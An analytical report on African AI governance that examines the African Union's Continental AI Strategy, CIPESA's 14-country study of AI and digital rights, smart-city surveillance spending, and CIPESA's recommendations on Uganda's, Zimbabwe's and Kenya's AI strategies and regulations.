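# Juliet Nanfuka and CIPESA on AI governance in Africa

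## Who are Juliet Nanfuka and CIPESA, and what does the African Union's AI strategy say?

Juliet Nanfuka is Research and Communications Officer at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital rights organisation that works on technology policy across Africa. Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, applied to the internet and other digital systems. In 2025 and 2026 CIPESA published a good deal on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. The African Union (AU), a body of 55 African states, endorsed a central continent-wide document in that field, the Continental AI Strategy, in July 2024. The strategy creates no legal duties, so its effect depends on what governments do with it.

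### Nanfuka's work

According to CIPESA's staff page, Nanfuka has a Bachelor of Journalism from Rhodes University in South Africa, where she specialised in writing and digital media, and later completed a course in social innovation management at the Amani Institute in Nairobi. Her background is in digital rights, media and market research across East and Southern Africa. Her page on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's website lists one earlier paper, an overview titled *Digital Access and Economic Transformation in Africa* (March 2022).

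Nanfuka has published little on AI under her own name. *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report* (Nanfuka, 2025) presents the findings of a CIPESA study of AI and democracy in 14 countries. *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries* (Nanfuka, 2025) describes a year of training and policy drafting on data. Three articles from 2026 cover related subjects. *Uganda’s Election and the Lingering Legacy of Internet Blockage* (Nanfuka, 2026) discusses the order to cut public internet access two days before the January vote. *Is Africa’s Digital Future Being Bargained Away?* (Nanfuka, 2026) discusses foreign influence on African technology policy, and *CIPESA and UNESCO Partner on Project to Strengthen Climate Change Information Integrity* (Nanfuka, 2026) announces a project on climate disinformation.

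Nanfuka does not discuss the Continental AI Strategy in any of these five articles. She comes closest in the essay on foreign influence, where she names two other AU instruments, on data and on cybersecurity, as tools that African governments already have, and adds that implementation lags in many states. CIPESA's comment on the AI strategy comes from her colleagues Paul Kimumwe, a senior programme officer and media trainer; Edrine Wanyama, a lawyer who manages the legal programme; and Raylenne Kambua, who works on Kenya. Other CIPESA articles on AI carry only the byline "CIPESA Writer". Neither her colleagues' comments nor these articles should be read as Nanfuka's personal view, and nor should her article on the 14-country study, which mostly relays what other people found.

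### CIPESA, its Forum and its reports

CIPESA does research, trains officials and journalists, gives grants to smaller groups and sends comments to governments that are drafting laws. Its executive director, Wairagala Wakabi, has worked there since 2006. It runs some projects with partners, including UNESCO and the German development agency GIZ.

Each year CIPESA hosts the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, a meeting of officials, regulators, researchers, companies, journalists and activists. CIPESA's *FIFAfrica26 Is One Month Away* (2026) gave the dates of the latest forum as 28 September to 1 October 2026, in Mauritius. It was the 13th, and CIPESA's *Mauritius Set to Host Africa’s Leading Internet Freedom Forum* put expected attendance at more than 500, in person and online. CIPESA's *Building Policies and Practices That Enable Responsible AI Use in Civil Society* describes an AI workshop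 that CIPESA and the Thomson Reuters Foundation held there on legal risks and safeguards for civil society groups.

CIPESA has also launched its yearly study, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa*, at the Forum. The 2024 edition was the 11th and dealt with technology in elections, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Digital authoritarianism a growing concern, says State of Internet Freedom in Africa* (2024). The next edition, CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), was on AI. Its acknowledgements list Wakabi, Wanyama, Lillian Nalwoga, Kimumwe and Victor Kapiyo as the editorial team, which did not include Nanfuka.

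### How the AU wrote the strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) describes how it was developed. In 2019, the AU's technical committee on communication and ICT met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to look into a common African position, a continent-wide skills plan, and a think tank that could recommend joint projects. In November 2023, the same committee approved a conceptual framework. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed the framework and told the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to turn it into a full strategy without delay.

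The Commission moved fast, taking about three months from consultation to endorsement, a short time to consult a continent. It held online consultations on four topics in April 2024 and had a draft ready for validation in May. The Executive Council endorsed the final text at its 45th ordinary session, held in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July, and the African Union announced the endorsement in August.

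A task force guided the drafting, with members from AU departments, the AU's working group on AI, regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in the south), the UN Economic Commission for Africa and UNESCO. UNESCO's contribution was considerable. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credit it with "Technical and Financial support". In the July version, the Commission thanks UNESCO for technical support but does not mention money. UNESCO's own work appears throughout the final text, including its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and its method for assessing the ethical impact of a system.

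### Five areas, fifteen actions

The executive summary has five focus areas and fifteen actions. (A later chapter counts six areas, because there governance stands on its own instead of falling under risk.) Sorted by subject, with the AU's own numbering in brackets, the actions are these:

| Focus area | Actions |
|---|---|
| Using AI for development | AI in public services (1 of 4 adoption actions, no. 2); in sectors such as farming, health and education (3); in private firms (4); support for start-ups (5) |
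| Building capabilities | Datasets and computing (6); information integrity and media literacy (7); skills (8); research (9) |
| Reducing risks | Governance and regulation, regional and national (1); ethical principles (10); technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Investment | More public and private money for AI (12) |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa (13); a larger part in global AI governance (14); partnerships with other regions (15) |

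Eight of the fifteen are about spreading AI or building the means to make it, and three are mainly about rules. That balance fits the African Union's view that having too little AI is at least as much of a problem for Africa as having too much. The AU notes, for instance, that the continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023.

The AU Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan that allows for differences between member states, commission African-led research on the risks of AI, raise money, and survey existing research centres. It is also to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security and set up an expert group on AI's implications for peace and security on the continent.

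The African Union (AU) says member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy. Each should write a national strategy for developing, using and governing AI, declare AI a national priority, train and keep specialists, support start-ups, and develop regulation for the safety and security problems of advanced systems. The AU wants governments to base the design of their national strategies on open public consultation that includes civil society.

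The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising and the creation of an advisory board. A mid-term review follows in 2027, and the second phase begins in 2028 with the core projects. The section on resources gives no funding figure. The AU and its members are to invest and to "work with all partners to mobilise financing", and a separate financing strategy is still to come.

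### Rights, existing law and safety

The AU strategy's guiding principles include a commitment that AI in Africa will respect the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, and in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The strategy lists discrimination by biased systems, breaches of privacy, election manipulation and unlawful surveillance among the risks of AI.

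The AU proposes independent national institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and offer redress to people whose rights a system has violated. It also proposes public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, listing the groups they may affect, the incidents they have caused and how to complain. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build novel, large-scale systems with major effects on African societies. A state that adopted all of this would have a fairly strong regime, but these are recommendations, and the strategy contains no penalty for a government that ignores them.

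The AU recommends that governments use existing laws first. It names nine kinds of law that bear on AI, including those on data protection, consumer protection, competition, access to information and whistleblowing, and calls enacting and fully implementing them "a crucial first step". It says governments should then look for gaps, such as in labour protection for gig workers, standards for the AI that public bodies buy, and approval of AI as a medical device. For any new rules that are needed, the AU recommends a risk-based approach and promises model legislation that states could adapt.

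"Safety" in the strategy means something close to security. A safe system keeps intruders out and does not leak data, and any breaches are noticed and fixed in time. The AU also lists threats from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), taken from a British government paper: fraud and cyberattacks, damage to political trust from synthetic media, and physical danger as AI enters infrastructure and weapons. The strategy also describes how an AI system's false prediction of conflict could start to come true, as one side raises its guard and the other sees this and does the same. The chapter on global governance discusses debates about the existential risks of AI and recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in those debates.

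### A strategy, a treaty and a statute

When the Executive Council endorses a strategy, member states agree on a direction, but the strategy is not legally binding. Citizens cannot sue under it, and courts cannot order a government to follow it.

A treaty, by contrast, is legally binding, but only on the states that join it. The AU's nearest example is the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention. The AU adopted it in 2014, but it did not enter into force until 8 June 2023, after enough states had ratified it. Kimumwe (2026), in *Rethinking Africa’s Approach to the Politics of AI Governance and Regulation*, counts 16 ratifications. The convention does not legally bind the other 39 AU members.

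A national statute binds people, companies and usually public bodies inside one country, and regulators and courts can enforce it. Kenya has had a Data Protection Act since 2019. In *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya’s Draft Guidance Notes on AI*, Kambua cites a 2025 Kenyan High Court judgment against Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises. The court found that Worldcoin had processed the data of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans without first assessing the impact on data protection. The Continental AI Strategy could not have produced that ruling by itself.

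The AU has a second non-binding instrument that bears on AI, the 2022 AU Data Policy Framework. It advises states on how to govern data and let it move across borders, and the AI strategy relies on it wherever data comes up.

### Is a non-binding strategy worth having?

One complaint about the strategy is that states can ignore it. Kimumwe argues that African governments tend to sign up to progressive texts, often modelled on ones from the global North and drafted without much consultation, and then run out of political will and money. The evidence includes the nine years it took to bring the Malabo Convention into force and the six-year wait for the AU's protocol on the rights of persons with disabilities. Both examples are treaties, however. They show that AU instruments are slow to take effect, which is as much a reason not to wait for a binding AI treaty as a reason not to have a strategy.

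Another complaint concerns duplication. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, and the AU High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, a group of expert advisers, worked on AI at the same time as the Commission. AUDA-NEPAD presented an early draft roadmap for 2024 to 2033 as a contribution towards a continental strategy, which was a sensible division of labour. But the introduction to AUDA-NEPAD's white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, describes the paper as "This Continental Strategy". The same words appear in the High-Level Panel's roadmap for 2025 to 2030, also titled *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*. An official in a small ministry looking for the AU's AI strategy could understandably find the wrong document. The Commission's text has the better claim to the name because the Executive Council endorsed it in Accra.

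Defenders can give the standard reply, which CIPESA made about the data framework. Its *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief* concedes that the framework, like most instruments of its type, does not bind AU members, but still calls it "an authoritative reference source". The idea is that a shared text gives governments a starting point for their own laws and gives critics a standard to hold them to.

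Nanfuka provides some evidence that a non-binding AU text can shape national policy. In July 2025, she reports, more than 60 people from government, civil society, universities and business met in Maseru to compare Lesotho's draft Data Management Policy with the AU Data Policy Framework. The draft was then revised, and a further meeting validated it in October. Liberia began drafting a data governance policy on the same model. CIPESA also trained judges and senior staff of the East African Court of Justice on the framework, and the court's president, Nestor Kayobera, said the court might not be able to handle data cases if it did not follow developments in the digital field. This is CIPESA's account of its own project, and a validated policy is still not a law. Still, by this account, the framework influenced Lesotho's policy within about three years, which took workshops, staff and support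 from GIZ.

Kimumwe notes that 40 African countries have data protection laws while 16 have ratified the Malabo Convention, and interprets the gap as a disconnect between national reform and continental commitment. The gap could also be read as good news for nonbinding instruments, since states will apparently legislate on a subject without first committing to a treaty on it, though the figures don't show whose model those states followed.

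### What had happened by late 2026

The clearest change is in national AI strategies. In an annex, the African Union counted six countries with stand-alone strategies in mid-2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Two years later, Kimumwe names twelve countries with a policy or strategy, in a list he does not claim is complete, and six more that are working on one. The two counts are hard to compare because Kimumwe dates Rwanda's policy to 2019 while the AU dates it to 2023, and the AU's six do not include the Ghanaian strategy that he dates to October 2022. Still, Kenya's 2025 strategy and Zimbabwe's strategy for 2026 to 2030 are both new since Accra.

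It is hard to say how much of this is due to the AU. Governments around the world were already writing AI strategies before 2024, and some would have continued anyway. Funding is also uncertain. Kenya estimated that its strategy would cost 152 billion shillings over five years, but Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget.

There is evidence of meetings related to the AU Commission's own tasks. The African Union has publicised an event on developing national AI policies, held after the strategy was adopted. In April 2025 the Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, spoke at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali about making the continent a leader in AI, as ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025) reported. Speeches and workshops are the easy tasks, and they do not show that the advisory board, the ethics board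 or the annual safety conference exists. The phase that was meant to produce the advisory board ends at the close of 2026, and the AU has scheduled its review of progress for 2027.

Outside commentators have stressed that much depends on how the strategy is implemented. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) welcomed it within weeks and named international partnerships and data governance as gaps. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that regional frameworks like this one need national commitments and strong state institutions to support them.

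### How CIPESA uses the strategy

CIPESA measures national policy against the strategy, which it can do without waiting for the AU Commission. Wanyama found that Zimbabwe's national AI strategy was broadly in line with the AU's priorities but had too few safeguards. When Kenya's data protection regulator published draft guidance on AI, CIPESA objected that the draft cited only Kenyan law. Kambua notes that it left out the Continental AI Strategy, the Malabo Convention and the AU Data Policy Framework.

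The method works best where the AU was specific. In August 2026 CIPESA commented on Kenya's draft AI policy and asked for civil society to have a seat on the steering committee, the top decision-making level. Kambua says this would bring Kenya into line with the AU strategy and UNESCO's Recommendation. The AU strategy supports the request by calling for national bodies "comprising all stakeholders" to oversee the development of AI governance, although it does not mention steering committees.

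The African Union's AI strategy gives less support to one of CIPESA's main demands, that Kenya make human rights impact assessments mandatory for high-risk AI. Such an assessment examines, before and during a system's use, whose rights the system could harm and how to prevent it. The AU describes impact assessments in general as best practice, and recommends them before and after deployment to protect gender equality and diversity, but neither passage amounts to a general requirement.

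## What did CIPESA find about AI and its regulation in 14 African countries?

CIPESA's broadest study of AI is the 2025 State of Internet Freedom report, launched at its Forum in Windhoek, Namibia, in September 2025. The report examines what AI does for digital rights and civic space (people's room to speak, organise and protest), what risks it brings, and how governments regulate it. Its main finding on regulation is that none of the 14 countries had a law specifically on AI. CIPESA also claims that stronger democracies will benefit more from AI. Nanfuka puts that claim near the top of her article *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications*, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the finding on regulation.

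### Who did the research, and how

The study covers Egypt and Tunisia in the north; Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria and Cameroon in the west and centre; Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda in the east; and South Africa, Namibia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique in the south. CIPESA names one researcher for each country except Ghana, which had two. Wanyama, one of the editors, covered Uganda. Nanfuka was not one of the researchers.

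The researchers reviewed existing literature, compared national laws and policies, and interviewed "key informants", people chosen for their knowledge. CIPESA looked for them in universities, civil society, government, the media, companies and the tech community, and among social media users. It does not explain why it chose these 14 countries, how many people it interviewed or what it asked them. The footnotes name only three interviewees, all interviewed in Cape Town in July 2025: Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, Shaun Russell of Open Up and Ella Alcock of Open Cities Lab. There may have been many more, since CIPESA promised confidentiality. *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Uganda* (Wanyama, 2025) describes its method as a literature review and mentions no interviews, so there may have been none in Uganda.

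A design like this is good for establishing that something exists. For example, one carefully verified deepfake is enough to show that deepfakes circulated during an election. The design cannot show how common they were or whether they changed any votes. It is also a poor basis for comparing countries, because a country with more active fact-checkers will supply more cases.

### What AI is good for

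South Africa's tax authority has an online chatbot for taxpayers, the SARS AI Assistant. CIPESA adds that the authority reportedly uses AI products to make 75% of its tax assessments, a figure from a blog post by Microsoft, which sells such products. Nanfuka treats the chatbot and the assessment products as one, describing an AI assistant "for tax assessments".

In Kenya, the Machakos County government has a budget tool called Sauti ya Bajeti ("Voice of the Budget"). According to CIPESA, residents can use it to query and track public spending in real time. The source is a web page headed "Launch an AI-Powered Budget Platform for Inclusive Governance", which sounds more like a plan than a result. CIPESA doesn't say how many people have used the tool.

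Ghana's Khaya is an open-source translator for Twi, Dagbani, Ga and Fante. It is needed because the big platforms do not support most African languages. During Ghana's 2024 elections, fact-checkers used AI to monitor social media, and ran WhatsApp chatbots and other services in 45 local languages.

The study includes few measured effects. In one example from Cameroon, agricultural advisers reported that pest-identification apps had cut farmers' crop losses by "up to 25%" in pilot areas, which is the best result rather than the typical one. CIPESA acknowledges that benefits are uneven and often concentrated in capitals and among better-funded organisations.

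### Deepfakes, propaganda and language

During South Africa's 2024 election campaign, a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) showed Donald Trump endorsing the MK Party. Another fake video showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress won. In Namibia that November, another fake showed Biden supporting the ruling Swapo Party. In February 2025, Kenya's principal secretary for foreign affairs shared a deepfake of the CNN presenter Fareed Zakaria discussing Kenya's peace diplomacy.

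CIPESA cites many such cases, but not all of them clearly involve AI. It includes a video about Bill Gates and "maggot milk", which the fact-check it cites identifies as an old video of a discontinued South African product. It also includes a clip from Senegal that was an old, altered recording of a different politician. Fakes of this kind predate generative AI, so counting them as AI cases makes the new problem look larger than the evidence shows.

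The Rwandan case is more clearly about AI. In June 2024, at least 464 pro-government accounts turned out to be using large language models, including ChatGPT, to produce about 650,000 messages on X, or about 1,400 per account. The messages imitated spontaneous support and crowded out critics. Nanfuka gives this as an example of government surveillance, but it is propaganda, and CIPESA more sensibly discusses it under disinformation. The case also does not establish that the government itself ran the accounts.

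AI also performs poorly in many African languages, which matters when platforms use it to decide which posts to remove. During the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, Ethiopia, platforms failed to detect genocidal content in local languages. CIPESA attributes this partly to a shortage of human moderators who spoke Tigrinya and Amharic at Facebook's Nairobi hub. Automated systems also wrongly remove posts, such as political satire in Kenya. Hickok (2025), in *Reflections on Internet Governance, Platform Accountability, and AI at FIFAfrica 2025*, describes a similar mistake raised at the Windhoek forum, the removal of content related to Namibia's Himba community, which Meta's Oversight Board overturned in June 2025.

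### Old laws, weak regulators

Without AI laws, governments rely on older laws on data protection, cybercrime, copyright and consumer protection. All 14 countries except Mozambique and Namibia had a data protection law.

In Uganda, for example, Wanyama points to section 27 of the Data Protection and Privacy Act, which gives people rights, including the right to be notified, when an organisation uses their personal data to make an automated decision. That section fits many AI systems quite well, though the Act does not address algorithmic bias. Wanyama also suggests that the rules on licensing telecommunications equipment could cover sophisticated chatbots, but a company launching one in Kampala would find it hard to tell whether they do.

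Older laws can still be useful, as the Kenyan ruling against Worldcoin showed. The court objected to the lack of proper consent as well as the missing impact assessment. CIPESA calls such laws a "stopgap", which seems right. Courts can use them against a company that collects people's data unlawfully, but they are less help in deciding who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

CIPESA also finds that the data protection authorities responsible for enforcing the laws lack money, staff and people who can audit complex AI systems. Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020, but CIPESA still listed the by-laws and data protection centre as pending in 2025. In Nigeria and South Africa, several public bodies work on AI without a clear division of roles. The finding about shortages is plausible, but CIPESA gives no budgets, staff numbers or caseloads, so readers cannot tell which regulators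 are weakest.

### Growth before rights?

The national AI strategies in CIPESA's study do address rights and accountability, though CIPESA finds that they mostly lack binding force, clear timelines and anyone responsible for enforcing them. Ghana's 2022 strategy explicitly linked AI to privacy and digital rights, Senegal's has a pillar on ethical AI, and Nigeria's lists transparency and accountability among its principles. These details support a milder claim than Nanfuka's, which is that the strategies "prioritise economic growth while neglecting human rights and accountability".

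Participation varied more than Nanfuka's summary suggests. Nigeria invited civil society, academics, companies and members of the diaspora to workshops on its strategy, and Kenya set up a working group and held several forums. South Africa took comments by email. Ghana held new consultations in April 2025 but involved civil society only to a limited extent. In Zimbabwe, the state dominated the process, and the telecoms regulator had not convened any stakeholder forums. Nanfuka's phrase "dominated by state actors" fits Zimbabwe much better than Nigeria. CIPESA's overall judgment, that consultation is often patchy and dependent on donors, allows for these differences.

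Governments concentrate on growth partly because Africa is short of the infrastructure and skills that AI requires. CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* ("uhuru" is Swahili for freedom) is an unsigned account of the Global AI Summit on Africa, which brought 2,000 participants from 97 countries to Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. It reports that Africa had less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, too little to train and run AI models, and that only 5% of its AI specialists had the computing power they needed for complex work. Many countries also lacked the necessary electricity, and the continent's young population had few of the relevant skills.

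The summit issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposes a USD 60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawn from public, private and philanthropic money, to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. At the time, the USD 60 billion was a target, not money already raised. The only signed agreement for which CIPESA gives an amount is the Gates Foundation's USD 7.5 million for an AI centre in Rwanda, with similar centres planned for Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. For comparison, African AI start-ups raised at least USD 220 million in venture capital in 2024.

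The steering committee of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, also endorsed an Africa AI Council to coordinate work across the continent on computing, data, skills, markets and governance.

A speaker from the host organisation said that AI could add USD 2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. Critics at a separate webinar the day before had called this projection too ambitious. Their criticism was reasonable, because USD 2.9 trillion is roughly Africa's entire annual output, based on CIPESA's own figure of USD 1,930 for average income per person. CIPESA still repeated the projection in the September study, next to an estimate that AI would raise GDP by 3%, without explaining how both figures could be right.

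CIPESA's advice after Kigali was also mostly about growth. CIPESA asked governments to find money for research, teach skills, widen internet access, build infrastructure, attract foreign investment and, last, make sure their laws promote safe and responsible AI. Faulting national strategies for the same order of priorities five months later is a little harsh.

### Do stronger democracies get better results?

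Nanfuka calls the political environment "a crucial determinant of AI's trajectory" and reports that strong democracies generally enable a positive outcome. She names South Africa, Ghana, Namibia and Senegal as likely to set the standard, and Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Rwanda as at risk of holding AI back or using it for repression.

CIPESA inferred this from country rankings. It looked up each country's scores on five indices of freedom, democracy, press freedom and governance, sorted the countries into groups, and reasoned about what AI would probably do in each group. It cites no interviews for this part. It cites its three named interviewees on other points, all about South Africa: public use of civic apps, lobbying by American tech companies, and a tool that simplifies government financial documents.

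CIPESA's tables allow a rough test. The one below lists the freedom scores from the American organisation Freedom House beside the consultancy Oxford Insights' scores for how ready each government is to use AI. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 100.

| Country | Freedom in the World 2025 | Government AI Readiness 2024 | CIPESA's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 81 | 52.9 | Strong democracy |
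| Ghana | 80 | 43.3 | Strong democracy |
| Namibia | 73 | 33.3 | Strong democracy |
| Senegal | 69 | 46.1 | Strong democracy |
| Kenya | 51 | 43.6 | Mixed prospects |
| Nigeria | 44 | 43.3 | Mixed prospects |
| Tunisia | 44 | 43.7 | Mixed prospects |
| Mozambique | 41 | 24.2 | Lowest rankings |
| Uganda | 34 | 34.6 | Not placed |
| Zimbabwe | 26 | 32.6 | Lowest rankings |
| Rwanda | 21 | 51.3 | Mixed prospects |
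| Egypt | 18 | 55.6 | Lowest rankings |
| Ethiopia | 18 | 38.3 | Lowest rankings |
| Cameroon | 15 | 33.5 | Lowest rankings |

Freedom and AI readiness scores are only weakly correlated across the 14 countries. The correlation is about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, though 14 countries are too few to settle much either way. Egypt ranks first on readiness, yet only Cameroon has a lower freedom score. Namibia ranks third on freedom and third from last on readiness. Freer countries were not consistently further ahead on policy either. Egypt was planning an AI law in 2025, while Namibia had neither a finished AI strategy nor a data protection law.

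A defender of the claim could reply that readiness is the wrong thing to measure, because a government can be very ready to use AI and then use it to watch its critics. That is fair, but it changes the claim to say that freer countries are less likely to turn AI against their own people. This new claim is more plausible, since freer countries have courts, newspapers and opposition parties that can object. It is also partly circular, because governments that spy on their critics get low freedom scores for doing so.

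Rwanda is the hardest country to classify. It adopted a national AI policy in 2023, has had a data protection law since 2021, hosted the Kigali summit and aims to develop 50 AI applications within four years. But it scores 21 out of 100 for freedom and ranks 146th of 180 countries for press freedom, and according to CIPESA, the phone spyware Pegasus has been used against journalists and dissidents there. CIPESA puts Rwanda among the countries with "mixed prospects", alongside Kenya, Nigeria and Tunisia, while Nanfuka puts it with Cameroon, Egypt and Ethiopia. Her grouping better fits Rwanda's record on freedom, but its ability to use AI places it near South Africa. A single ranking from good prospects to bad cannot show both, and Rwanda's record suggests that a government can be good at adopting AI without becoming more tolerant of criticism.

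### AI surveillance in 11 countries

A later study gives more evidence on how governments use AI against their own citizens. Wakabi, CIPESA's executive director, edited it with the digital rights researcher Tony Roberts, and the Institute of Development Studies in Britain published it in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the study covered Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. CIPESA's 2025 study also covered eight of these countries.

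"Smart city" surveillance systems connect street cameras to a command centre and use software to recognise faces and number plates. According to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*, the 11 governments have spent at least USD 2.1 billion on these systems, mostly with Chinese suppliers. The largest totals are over USD 470 million in Nigeria, USD 456 million in Mauritius and USD 219 million in Kenya, according to Inter Press Service. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, has spent around USD 350 per person, compared with about USD 2 in Nigeria. The true totals are probably higher, because governments often keep this spending secret.

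In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview from April 2026, Wakabi says there is no compelling evidence that the systems have achieved their stated purpose in any of the 11 countries. That is a reason to doubt the claims used to sell them, but it does not prove that the cameras have no effect on crime. Wakabi also says that governments consistently use the systems to monitor dissent, though the examples in the interview are narrower. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, the authorities have identified and tracked protesters and opposition leaders, and in Mozambique cameras have reportedly been installed in areas where the opposition is strong. For Senegal and Zambia, Wakabi argues only that the terrorism threat is too low to justify the expense.

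This gives some support to the narrower claim about democracy. The reported abuses are in countries that score 41 or less for freedom. Senegal, one of CIPESA's strong democracies, also bought the equipment, but Wakabi gives no example of its use against critics. However, Wakabi found that none of the 11 countries, not even Senegal, had a legal framework able to balance security against human rights, so a future Senegalese government could misuse the cameras without first changing the law.

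## What does CIPESA want national AI strategies and laws to contain?

In its 2025 study, CIPESA asked governments to pass comprehensive AI laws, make human rights impact assessments mandatory, and set up independent bodies able to audit AI systems. It has since made more specific requests in three countries. Uganda was still drafting a strategy, Zimbabwe had just adopted one, and Kenya had a strategy, a draft policy, draft guidance from a regulator and a bill before the Senate. Nanfuka is not named as an author on any of this work. CIPESA's article on Uganda has no named author, Wanyama wrote the one on Zimbabwe, and Kambua wrote the one on Kenya.

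### Uganda: a strategy still in draft

Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance is preparing a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies, and CIPESA sent recommendations to the taskforce in charge. Other groups did too, including the privacy organisation Unwanted Witness, which submitted *On the Development of Uganda's National Emerging Technologies Strategy* in March 2026.

CIPESA asks for mandatory human rights impact assessments of AI in sensitive sectors such as healthcare, agriculture, education, taxation, law enforcement and social protection. It also wants high-risk systems to be transparent, auditable and open to independent oversight, whether a ministry or a company runs them. The list of sectors is so broad that it would cover an app that identifies maize pests, a use CIPESA itself mentions as a benefit of AI. A regulator that had to check every such app would have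 less time for police face recognition. It would be better to require assessments based on what a system decides about people rather than on its sector.

The submission also covers systems already in use. CIPESA says digital lenders and mobile money services profile millions of Ugandans and score their credit automatically, with little transparency. A rule that applied only before launch would not cover these systems.

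CIPESA wants developers to build AI systems with representative local datasets. A credit model trained on salaried borrowers abroad, for instance, could misjudge a Kampala market trader whose income changes every week. CIPESA also asks the government to fund research centres, universities and start-ups. It wants civil society, academics, technical experts and affected communities to help shape the strategy, and it wants platforms for citizens to support several languages and be usable by people who read little. In Kenya, CIPESA asked for a seat on a particular committee, but here it asks more generally for "meaningful involvement".

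Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance would probably agree with much of this in principle. Its *Artificial Intelligence* quotes an official identified as Mr Ruyooka, who said the strategy would cover ethics, standards and governance as well as investment, and would align with UNESCO's recommendations. CIPESA goes further by asking for dedicated legal measures on automated decisions, discrimination, redress and the AI that public bodies buy.

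### Zimbabwe: good priorities, few safeguards

President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched Zimbabwe's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 on 13 March 2026, according to African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute*. The government had consulted people in Harare, Bulawayo and Masvingo in August and September 2025, and Cabinet approved the text in October, which left little time to act on what they said.

The strategy has six pillars:

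- talent and capacity
- infrastructure and "computational sovereignty", or the ability to store data and run AI at home
- adoption of AI across public services and private industry
- governance, ethics and regulation
- research, development and innovation
- international collaboration

In *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy*, Wanyama calls Zimbabwe's approach a practical path and says other African countries could learn from it. Wanyama finds that Zimbabwe shares the Continental AI Strategy's emphasis on coordinated governance, digital sovereignty and innovation in particular sectors. Zimbabwe plans common governance benchmarks for fields such as health, finance and farming. Its plans to use AI against crop disease and in mining also fit the African Union's priorities on climate resilience and the use of resources.

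Zimbabwe's strategy is a weaker match for the AU strategy's recommendations on safeguards. Wanyama says that the country needs clearer rules on data security, intellectual property, algorithmic bias and institutional accountability, and that its strategy falls short of UNESCO's Recommendation on ethics and privacy. Wanyama also objects to Zimbabwe's opaque "smart city" surveillance. MISA's *Implications of Zimbabwe’s National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* adds that people change their behaviour when they think someone is watching, and that the effect grows when AI flags their messages as risky.

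Wanyama also cites Zimbabwe's score of 0 for governance in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. The index came out before the strategy, so the score shows where Zimbabwe started but can't be used to judge whether the strategy will work.

### Kenya: comments on the data regulator's draft guidance

CIPESA commented on two guidance notes drafted by Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, one on AI and one on emerging technologies. The notes are meant to explain how organisations can comply with the Data Protection Act.

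The draft AI note would require an organisation to carry out an adequacy assessment, a check that the destination protects personal data well enough, before sending AI-processed personal data abroad. Kambua warns that this could trigger blanket data localisation, a general requirement to keep data inside Kenya, and hinder cloud computing and AI services hosted elsewhere.

For example, a Nairobi clinic that uses an AI model hosted in Ireland sends patient data abroad with every question. If the clinic's lawyers can't tell whether Ireland passes the test, the safe choice is a local server, and if no local server runs a suitable model, the clinic may have to go without the technology. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing a list of approved destinations. CIPESA's own proposal is to align the assessments with the AU Data Policy Framework and the digital trade protocol of the African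 Continental Free Trade Area. In its comments on the second note, it adds that Kenya should require localisation only where a statute specifically demands it.

CIPESA is more supportive of storing data locally in its work on Zimbabwe, where Wanyama presents local infrastructure as a route to sovereignty. The two positions are compatible, since a government can build data centres without forcing anyone to use them. But a government that has paid for them will be tempted to require their use.

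Several comments are about gaps in what the AI note covers:

- **Face and iris scans.** The note prohibits only real-time biometric surveillance without legal authority. Police could still run face recognition on stored footage, which CIPESA considers just as great a privacy risk.
- **Elections.** The note's table of high-risk AI leaves out political uses. CIPESA wants it to include voter micro-targeting and synthetic political media before the 2027 general election.
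- **Social media.** CIPESA wants regular audits of the algorithms that choose what people see, since Kenyans meet AI there more than in office software.
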